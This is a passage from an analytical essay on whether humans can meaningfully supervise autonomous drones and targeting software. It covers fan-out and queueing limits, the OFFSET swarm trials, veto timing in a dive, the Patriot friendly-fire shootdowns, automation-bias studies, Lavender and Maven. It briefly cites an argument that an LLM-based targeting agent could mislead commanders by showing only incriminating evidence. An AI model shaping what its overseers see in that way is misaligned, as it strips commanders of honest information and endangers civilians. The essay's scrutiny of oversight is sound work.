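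Almost no one was blamed for the Kabul strike. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, publicly took responsibility, but in December the defence secretary accepted a recommendation to punish nobody. When enough people contribute to a mistake, each person's share can seem too small to punish. This is the opposite of what Elish describes, but it protects the system just as well.

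Her idea fits best where one person must quickly approve what others have prepared. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended. His legal officer has 30 of those seconds to advise him. He has never met the people who spent sixteen hours building the case, and he cannot fully audit the software, yet he is accountable for the strike under Australian law.

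The article suggests that army units try requiring a second officer to approve riskier strikes, having the legal officer work through five set questions, and recording the software and evidence behind every recommendation. These are sensible, but the record also needs to show how long the commander had to decide and who prepared the case. If it contains little except his signature, he would be even more likely than he is now to take the blame for failures he had little control over.

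### What the recordings make possible

A good reply to much of this criticism is that outsiders can make it only because the chain leaves a record. The Uruzgan file runs to about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews and a 76-page transcript of the Predator crew's conversations and radio calls. An entry in the ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation (Part 2 of 28)* (2011) dates the file's public release to May 2011. Because the video of the Kabul strike still existed, Said's team could find the child in it. Soldiers who fire on a car at a checkpoint seldom leave a comparable record.

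A munition that searches for targets without a data link may leave much less evidence. Investigators could probably establish who launched it and with what settings. But unless it had transmitted the images its software used to choose the target, they would usually be destroyed with the weapon. Investigators would then struggle to determine whether a mistaken strike resulted from a bad order, a faulty sensor or a software error.

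A recording does little good if only the people who made the mistake can see it. The American military publicly defended the Kabul strike for nearly three weeks, and admitted the error a week after the New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews. Said's full report is classified. Even the Uruzgan transcript became available to the Los Angeles Times only through a freedom of information request.

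Investigations also begin with strikes that went wrong. If an analyst had said "child" and the pilot had turned away, no general would have written a report, so two disasters can't show how often such a chain prevents one. Holder asks governments to publish the records of apparently successful strikes as well. By his account, Uruzgan is still the only operation for which the public can read an armed drone crew's full conversation.

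## How many drones one person can supervise

A crew of three, a team of analysts in Florida and staff at a headquarters in Kandahar all watched the video from the Predator over Uruzgan. Developers of drone swarms want to put one person in charge of dozens of aircraft. Whether that person can cope depends on what they have to do for each drone, and most of the published evidence is about telling drones where to fly.

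### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of drones one person can supervise effectively at once her fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a drone goes on working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long its supervisor then needs to get it working acceptably again. (They called this interaction effort, because most of it is thinking, which is hard to time.)

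Their example is a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. While it drives, the user can attend to other robots, so

fan-out = 1 + NT/IT

where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. If a drone can fly for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the supervisor can serve four others before the first one needs her again. Her fan-out is 1 + 60/15, or five.

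This assumes that the drones take turns. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and a drone may also wait because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, WT:

fan-out = 1 + NT/(IT + WT)

With 15 seconds of waiting, the supervisor in the example can manage 1 + 60/30, or three drones.

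Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting time in a simulation in which one operator supervised four highly autonomous aircraft attacking air defences. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even when the software ran nearly everything and left the operator only the exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. They also cite studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, whereas the original formula assumes the supervisor is always busy.

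Researchers still use the formula to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026) applied a version of it to inspection drones, each of which needed its pilot's attention about once every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a lost satellite signal occupied the pilot for about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

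### Why approving attacks is different

Better software raises the fan-out for flying. A drone that can steer round a tree by itself has a longer neglect time, meaning the operator can leave it unattended for longer. But better software also gives the operator more approvals to handle. A drone that searches a road twice as fast finds targets about twice as often, so with a human in the loop it sends about twice as many approval requests.

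The supervisor also has to judge each target separately, whereas one course correction can serve a whole swarm flying the same way. After establishing that one lorry is carrying a launcher, she still knows very little about the next one. She has to check that vehicle, the people near it and anything that has changed since the drone first saw it.

The formula also depends on what counts as working acceptably. In the robot example, Olsen and Goodrich measure how fast the robot approaches its goal. They warn that this can mislead, because a robot may make excellent progress into a dead end and then have to back out. A drone diving at the wrong target, such as a bus, would also score well on this measure.

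### A queue of requests

A better model for approvals is a queue, like the one at a shop with a single till. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation that models drone supervision this way. In it, one operator sends a mixed team of aircraft, boats and submarines to identify and attack enemies.

Suppose that requests to attack reach one supervisor at random moments and that she takes them in order. A review takes her 20 seconds on average. Most are shorter and a few are much longer. She can then complete three a minute if she never pauses. If λ requests arrive each minute, the chance that an answer takes longer than t minutes, including the wait, is

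P(T > t) = e^(−(3 − λ)t)

The table gives the results for t = 1. The second column applies if each drone detects something to refer to the supervisor once every ten minutes.

| Requests a minute | Drones | Share of time she is busy | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 23% | 26 s | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 33% | 30 s | 14% |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 60 s | 37% |
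| 2.5 | 25 | 83% | 120 s | 61% |
| 3 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

The original fan-out formula gives a limit of 30 of these drones per supervisor, since each needs 20 seconds of attention in every 600. But with 30 drones, the queue keeps growing. If the army wants nine in ten answers to arrive within a minute, the limit is about seven drones, even though the supervisor will then have nothing to review for more than three-quarters of her shift.

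Delays also grow faster than the workload. Going from 20 drones to 25 adds a quarter to her work but doubles the average time to an answer. At a 70 per cent workload, where Cummings and Mitchell put the onset of serious trouble, about 41 per cent of answers take over a minute. That figure assumes tiredness has not yet slowed her down.

Suppose an attack must start within a minute of the request or the target will be gone. At 2.5 requests a minute, 150 arrive in an hour, and the supervisor cannot answer about 91 of them in time, even if the radio link works perfectly. With the human in the loop, those 91 attacks do not happen. If the drones can wait, they circle instead, using up their batteries while the information that prompted each request goes out of date. With the human on the loop and a one-minute veto period, the 91 attacks go ahead before she has finished looking at them.

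The model is rough. She would do somewhat better if the software deleted expired requests, because she would waste no time on them. But real requests bunch together, since a convoy produces twenty at once and an empty road none. The 20 seconds is also an assumption. It may be plenty for a tank in an open field but very little for a lorry that might have children in the back.

### OFFSET: one commander and a hundred robots

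The largest published trials of one person commanding a swarm come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its teams tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at army training grounds built to look like towns. The goal was to launch 250 vehicles from a small area (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*).

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. They studied the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team's swarm included up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots, with simulated vehicles added on some days. One swarm commander at a time directed it through a virtual-reality headset. The commander could give an order to chosen vehicles, or name a building to search and let the software pick them. Other people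 changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and looked after the network.

To measure workload, the researchers estimated it every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 counted as overload, or about 3 per cent. This is a good result for the interface, but it needs several qualifications:

- There were only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week.
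- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. Looking is most of this job.
- The average covers quiet periods and hours lost to technical faults. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, the share was 16 per cent over the first 35 minutes.

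The swarm also spent much of its time not working. Vehicles blocked one another over the launch area, and the commander had to nudge them or give them new orders. On 17 November the mobile data network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half. Later that day the commander launched the swarm in strong wind, and the display showed no vehicle positions for about four minutes. Drones of one older type began falling from the sky almost at once, but the commander could not start recalling them until six minutes after launch. The longest spell of overload in the exercise, just over four minutes, came while the commander was dealing with faulty software.

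On the last day, DARPA wanted its largest swarm yet. The team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area and used two commanders, each responsible for half of the team's part of the town. The researchers recorded one commander's workload, which stayed within the normal range, though the network failed again. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about another OFFSET system, used the same exercise to test whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

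OFFSET showed that one trained person can send about a hundred robots to search a town where printed square codes on walls and boxes stand for enemies, bombs and civilians. A drone's camera read each code, and software looked up what it represented and triggered the drone's response. The trials did not measure how operators approve attacks, since nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a spade.

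One incident overloaded the commander because each choice needed individual care to avoid hurting somebody, as every engagement decision does. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the software would assign either kind to a task. The commander had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff near the real ones. The commander later named this as one of two occasions of feeling "red lined".

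### Smaller studies from 2025 and 2026

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the supervisor's job in the laboratory. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones between clips, but it fell when the swarm grew by eight. People also tended to find the work harder after a small decrease than when the swarm had been that size all along.

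The participants were members of the public recruited online, and spotting a missing dot is quite different from supervising an attack. Hunt and colleagues also say that software could do most such monitoring. Still, when a mothership releases eight drones together at the start of an attack, it produces the kind of jump that made participants less accurate.

Remote driving is a closer comparison, because the operator answers requests from vehicles that have got stuck. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), operators received up to four requests at once from automated vehicles at road works. With four requests, vehicles waited longest and performance varied most between operators. Drawing a vehicle's exact trajectory worked badly when there were several requests, and vehicles waited less when operators only had to give a path. Operators can answer simpler questions faster, but it is hard to simplify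 the question of whether to attack a lorry without leaving out information about the people beside it.

In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (Chen, Giannoli and Floreano, 2026), 14 people each flew a simulated swarm of 15 drones through an obstacle course. They controlled the direction, height and spacing of the swarm as a whole. They finished 19 per cent faster when they steered by leaning and moving their hands than when they used an ordinary transmitter, and crashed about as many drones either way. They saw the course through the camera of a single drone near the back of the swarm. That view is enough to steer 15 drones through a gate, but if the drones were about to attack 15 vehicles, the pilot would be unable to see most of the vehicles.

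### What makers and armies claim

There is less evidence for the systems now on sale or in service than for OFFSET. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets a group of drones divide up an attack among themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used it in combat more than 100 times. A typical group was three drones, run by a crew of three, compared with nine people without the software. Some units had used up to eight drones, and the company had tested 25 together and was planning a test with more than 100.

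That uses far fewer soldiers, but it still requires one person for each drone. Two of the three also had other jobs, planning and navigation. The combat record therefore provides little evidence about whether one supervisor could review the targets of 25 drones, let alone 100.

The largest claim comes from China, where state television showed a military swarm test in January 2026 and said that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. Launching 200 drones and keeping them in formation is an achievement, but software does nearly all of it. If each drone proposed one target an hour, the soldier would receive 3.3 requests a minute, more than the supervisor in the queue example can handle. He would have to review each target in much less than 20 seconds or leave some unreviewed.

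*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) lists several Western systems. Auterion has demonstrated its Nemyx software with fixed-wing and FPV drones from different manufacturers. Anduril intends its Lattice software to coordinate mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles, and US Special Operations Command has chosen the company to help integrate such systems. Germany's Helsing offers coordinated use of its HX-2 drones "under human oversight". A British government trial ended with a test bed of eight drones, fewer than the others, perhaps because the army now has to experiment with it. Borghoff and colleagues found little public evidence that any of these systems has a physically separate safeguard that could block a dangerous command if an enemy took over the software.

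In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) at the Californian firm MSBAI also report simulations, in which their software coordinates teams of 200 aircraft while a human sets the aims and approves consequential actions. They acknowledge that their best evidence comes from engineering and space applications, not from aircraft teams. A simulation can show that the software coordinates 200 aircraft, but to show that one person can supervise them, they would have to report how many approvals the person gave, how long each took and how many were wrong.

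| System | Number of vehicles | People in charge | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, final exercise | Up to 183 real, though never all active at once | 1, or 2 on the last day | Measured workload; coded targets |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 simulated | 1 | Measured flying; no targets |
| Swarmer | Usually 3 in combat; 25 in tests | 3 for a group of 3 | Press report, partly from the company |
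| Chinese demonstration | More than 200 | 1 | State television |
| GURU | 200 simulated | Unclear | Company paper |

### Asking the person less often

If one supervisor cannot keep up, designers can make each of her decisions cover more attacks. The usual methods are to have her approve targets in groups, to have her approve a plan in advance, and to alert her only to exceptions.

With group approval, the software presents ten targets and the operator accepts or rejects them together. This works well when one fact settles all ten, such as when they are launchers parked inside what she can see is a military base, but badly when they are lorries scattered along a public road. Suppose the software is right about each lorry 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. About four batches in ten will then contain at least one wrong target, which she will approve unless she spots it.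 To spot it she has to look at each lorry, and at 20 seconds per lorry that takes as long as approving them individually. If she spends only 20 seconds on the whole batch, she has two seconds for each lorry.

Approving a plan in advance saves more work. OFFSET's commanders loaded plans prepared before the mission, and one signal could send vehicles to a whole side of the town. In an armed version, one signal could permit every attack in that phase of the plan. The supervisor would have plenty of time to study the map and the rules for choosing targets. But like the planner of a GOGOL-M ambush, she could approve only a kind of target, without knowing who would be near it.

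A permission can also be narrow and still cover more than one attack. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, drones intercept an intruding aircraft only after a human authorises action against that particular target, and the authorisation expires after 15 seconds. Until then, the software may send another mission against the same target as long as the sensors keep confirming the threat. Borghoff and colleagues list this repeated release among the hazards they found only by running the software. Against a drone, it may do no harm. But if the target were a lorry, the first strike might stop it and the crew might get out to surrender, and a second drone could still attack under the same authorisation.

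Alerts for exceptions reduce the supervisor's workload most, because the software handles attacks it rates as clear and shows her only the doubtful ones. If it flags one target in ten, 25 drones send her one request every four minutes instead of ten requests, and the queue disappears. However, she no longer sees the other nine targets, and the software's confidence determines which ones she does see. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered. If the software classifies an ambulance as an armoured van with 99 per cent confidence, she gets no alert. When she does get one, she has to work out the situation from scratch, which is one reason why capacity still fell by 36 per cent in Cummings and Mitchell's study.

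Another remedy is to add a second supervisor. If two people share the queue of 2.5 requests a minute and each takes the next request when free, the share of answers that take over a minute drops from 61 per cent to about 8 per cent. Each supervisor still looks at one target at a time, for as long as before. Manufacturers have little reason to suggest this remedy, because armies buy swarms partly to avoid paying for a second person.

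## Whether a supervisor can stop a wrong attack in time

Even a supervisor watching a single drone has only a few seconds to act before it reaches its target. A supervisor on the loop can use them to veto the attack, which is the last chance to save a wrongly chosen lorry, while a supervisor in the loop can use them to withdraw her approval.

### The time budget of a veto

A veto takes six steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. The supervisor has to notice something odd in the picture, understand what it is, judge whether it is reason enough to stop, and give the command. The link then has to transmit the command, and the drone has to turn away. The Kabul strike team failed at the first step when they missed the child in their video.

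A drone that locks on to a lorry from 500 metres away and dives at 30 metres a second reaches it in 500/30, or 16.7, seconds. The supervisor has that long, minus the time the other steps take, to judge the attack.

The drone's obedience is a matter of physics. If it can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared, it needs √(2d/a) seconds to shift its path by d metres. At 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity, it needs 2 seconds to miss by 20 metres. An abort that reaches it less than 60 metres from the lorry therefore comes too late. For a drone that turns half as sharply, the limit is about 85 metres. (Even a 20-metre miss may kill somebody if the warhead explodes when the drone hits the road.)

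The human steps are harder to estimate because few people have timed drone supervisors in combat. American highway designers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to see a hazard and start braking, which is a fair proxy for the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem and press a button. FleetScape, a study of inspection drones, gives five seconds as the time a pilot needs to understand the situation after an alarm.

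| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, and later give the command | 2.5 s | Highway designers' allowance for drivers |
| Understand | 5 s | FleetScape |
| Transmission, both ways | 0.2 s | Digital video over Starlink |
| Obedience | 2 s | A 20-metre miss at 10 m/s² |
| Left for judgement | 7 s | 16.7 s minus the rest |

A supervisor with seven seconds to stop an attack has time to recognise an ambulance, but hardly enough to work out whether a man beside a lorry is unloading shells or flour. On the slowest satellite path, the supervisor would have about five seconds.

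The result changes quickly with distance and speed, because the other steps take 9.7 seconds however long the dive lasts.

| Distance at lock-on | Left for judgement at 30 m/s | Left for judgement at 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.3 s | None |
| 500 m | 7 s | None |
| 1,000 m | 24 s | 7 s |

These calculations also assume that the warning sign is visible from the start. If a bus comes round the bend when the drone is less than about 290 metres away, the supervisor cannot stop the attack even if she judges the scene instantly. A pilot who has followed the scene closely already understands it, so the limit for her is nearer 140 metres. But a supervisor with a queue of other requests may not look at this picture until the dive is over.

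A supervisor can stop an attack during the drone's dive only if the drone still accepts an abort command after lock-on. If its software ignores commands from that point, or jamming near the target blocks them, the supervisor can veto the attack only before the dive begins.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

More time does not guarantee a better decision. The best-documented failure of human supervision over an automated weapon occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide.

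*Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how operators control the system. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. The manufacturer describes Patriot as automated operation with "man-in-the-loop (human) override" (quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*), which amounts to on-the-loop control.

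Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, which moved too fast for a person to control each step of the engagement. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war. Hawley warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but by his account the warning had no effect.

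A Patriot crew fired on an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it electronically for the coded reply that friendly aircraft give, but got none. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

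The crew had completed every step of a decision, but the display had already labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria for such missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The lack of a transponder reply was also one of the criteria, so when the crew checked for a reply they were largely repeating the computer's work. The transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

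An independent source might have corrected the crew's picture, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, using the word for this isolation, not for automatic firing. It does not state the firing mode, but its wording suggests that the crew launched the missile themselves, whereas Hawley treats both shootdowns as consequences of the automatic mode.

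Waiting longer would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Patriot crew had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later traced to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired,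 and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

Central Command's account differs slightly from Hawley's. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database that summarises it, the battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the coordination centre made the same mistake. In both accounts, a second group of people failed to correct the first group's error. In Hawley's, the safeguard also depended on a human act, as in-the-loop control does, but the man who performed it did not know he was approving an attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and called it hindsight.

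### What changed after the shootdowns

The Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to get approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the panel still called the system a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these eleven engagements was against its own side.

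The British inquiry's reviewer asked for a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every kind of failure. These were probably the most useful changes for protecting later Tornado crews, and neither requires Patriot operators to make better decisions.

Major General Michael Vane, who ran Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". The Army afterwards taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added similar incidents to their training, but did not lengthen it much. In 2010 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. Hawley says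 that crews in later tests still made the same kind of mistake, especially when events did not follow the script.

He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if its switches let the crew intervene. He thinks defending against a mass missile attack requires automation, but he objects to expecting a person to watch a reliable machine for months and then correctly overrule it within a minute.

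Friendly fire of this kind still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after its strike group launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many causes, some systemic.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested for both in about 9,000 adults across nine countries.

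Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

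People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI rose and then fell with how much they knew about the technology. In the statistical model, those with the least background switched about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a switch may correct a wrong answer, so these rates measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it caused mistakes.

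In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

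This is encouraging, but cadets might stop fewer than 92 per cent of wrong attacks, because the 8.3 per cent figure excludes anyone who had already made the same mistake as the software. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. If they did about as well in the test, they got about 23 per cent wrong unaided, and the software's wrong advice would have confirmed those errors. Together with the 8 per cent who switched, this means about three in ten of the software's mistakes would have got through.

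The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials it counts. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which an AI advised them, so the count seems to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right.

The experiment's participants had an easier task than supervisors in a command post would. They had to give their own answer before hearing the advice, whereas a drone's supervisor usually sees the label "launcher" along with the picture. The advice was also wrong so often that participants had little chance to become complacent, but a supervisor whose program is right 99 times out of 100 gets very little practice at rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation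 than with automation whose accuracy varies.

The test also could not measure what people do when no adviser prompts them, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation matters most for on-the-loop control, where the supervisor's typical mistake is to do nothing.

### Software that recommends targets

Some software that armies now use proposes targets to a command centre long before a weapon is in the air. Staff need not review these targets within 16.7 seconds, so if the review is hurried, it is because of how the army has organised it.

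The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an unnamed intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that its analysts examined targets independently. Relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think it is likely incorrect that operators had only seconds. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept in a target under Israel's rules of engagement.

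If the fault lay in the 20-second reviews, longer ones might have caught more mistakes. But if commanders had decided that, for example, a 90 per cent chance of being right was enough, longer reviews would have changed little, because a conscientious analyst would still have approved the whole list, including the one person in ten who did not belong on it.

Less evidence is available on the 2026 war with Iran. The American military's Maven Smart System combines images and other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which let it attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, twenty people in an Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

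None of these figures measures how long a person spends reviewing a target. A commander who gets a file in minutes may still study it for an hour. But if a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, each target gets a hundredth as much human attention, unless the other staff were mostly copying data from one system to another. The Defense Department's usual answer is that a human operator has always been in the loop, which would be true whether the review took ten minutes or ten seconds.

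Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in drone and camera images, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. People still check the targets and decide which to attack. The article warns that exhausted staff will approve whatever they see because no operator can review so many. But an army can divide the work among several operators. At 20 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 67 hours, which is less than two people work in a week. At five minutes each, they take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. An army that deploys hundreds of thousands of soldiers can assign 25 to this work if it considers the checks worthwhile.

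In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, who writes on international law, argues that a person who approves a ready-made target never learns enough about its circumstances to make a legal judgement. A bigger staff would not resolve her objection. For instance, a civilian loses protection only while taking part in the fighting, and a match with a suspicious pattern of data does not show whether he is taking part now. She does not object to software that only displays information and leaves people to work out who is a target.

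Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes a related argument about agents built on large language models, which could choose on their own which sensors to consult and what to show a commander. She compares such an agent to a police officer who determines the outcome of a case by giving the prosecutor the evidence of guilt but not the alibi, so that the prosecutor brings the charge in good faith.

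Her comparison is good, but it also shows that the problem existed before the software. At Uruzgan, a human pilot kept the analysts' most important doubts from the ground commander. Investigators could at least question him and read his messages. They might learn as much from an agent's records if its designers make it keep the evidence it discarded as well as the evidence it used.

### Can training and better screens help?

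Defenders of human supervision can accept that operators are not always alert and still argue that armies have supervised automation badly and could do it better. Some evidence supports this. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, and paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. But cadets also knew more about AI and did better in practice, so the experiment cannot show that military training made the difference. Hawley recommends longer training on difficult cases, under officers who accept that the system makes mistakes. He says that people in air traffic control and on aircraft carrier decks do stay wary for years, but that Patriot units have not yet achieved this.

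The other proposal is to improve the supervisor's screen. The Cipher Brief recommends that software give a confidence score and its reasons with every target, and that commanders limit how many alerts one person receives, but it offers no test of these ideas. The Tornado met all the computer's criteria, so the computer might well have given it a high confidence score, which would not have saved the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some explanations, either too simple or too demanding, can increase misplaced trust. Making people check for themselves seems to work best. For example, a screen could hide the software's label until the supervisor has typed in her own.

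The article also suggests treating an approval rate near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. This is sensible, but the test is weak. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect supervisor approves 98 per cent of its targets, only two percentage points fewer than one who approves everything without looking. Commanders would learn more by planting known mistakes in the queue, as airport security services do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. If supervisors refuse 60 of 100 planted ambulances, the army knows they catch roughly 60 per cent of such mistakes. The planted targets would have to be impossible to attack.

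It would also need to plant genuine targets that look doubtful, because people also override machines when they shouldn't. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

All these remedies take time. Typing a label before seeing the software's would use up most of the seven seconds in a dive from 500 metres, so it can improve an approval given before the dive but can do little for a veto during it. A supervisor who has doubts during the dive is better off with a drone that can break off, climb and look again. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, but a supervisor watching a lorry from a command centre seldom faces such a threat. If the drone circles again, the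 worst that usually happens is that the lorry gets away.

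## What a drone does when the link breaks

A supervisor can order a drone to circle back for another pass only while her commands reach it. If the link fails, the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, which its makers or crew programmed in advance. Links tend to fail late in an attack, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers, so this behaviour often determines whether a doubtful attack goes ahead.

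### How a drone detects a lost link

A drone detects a lost link by the absence of messages. Because an operator who is only watching also sends no orders, ground stations commonly transmit a short signal at regular intervals to show that the connection still works. If no signal arrives for a set time, the drone begins its lost-link behaviour.

How long the drone should wait before reacting is a compromise. If half a second of silence triggers the reaction, every brief interruption spoils an attack. If the limit is five seconds, a drone diving at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres before it reacts, and nobody can stop it during that time. The Ukrainian crews whose Starshield connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds would have needed a limit longer than most dives last.

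The check also covers only signals from the ground to the drone, so the drone cannot detect that its video has stopped reaching the operator. If only the video fails, the drone carries on. An army that wants it to break off in that case must tell operators to order an abort whenever they lose sight of the target.

### Five lost-link behaviours

The table lists the main behaviours in order of growing autonomy. Their effect depends on whether a person had already chosen a target.

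| Behaviour | Link fails before a person chooses a target | Link fails after a person chooses a target |
|---|---|---|
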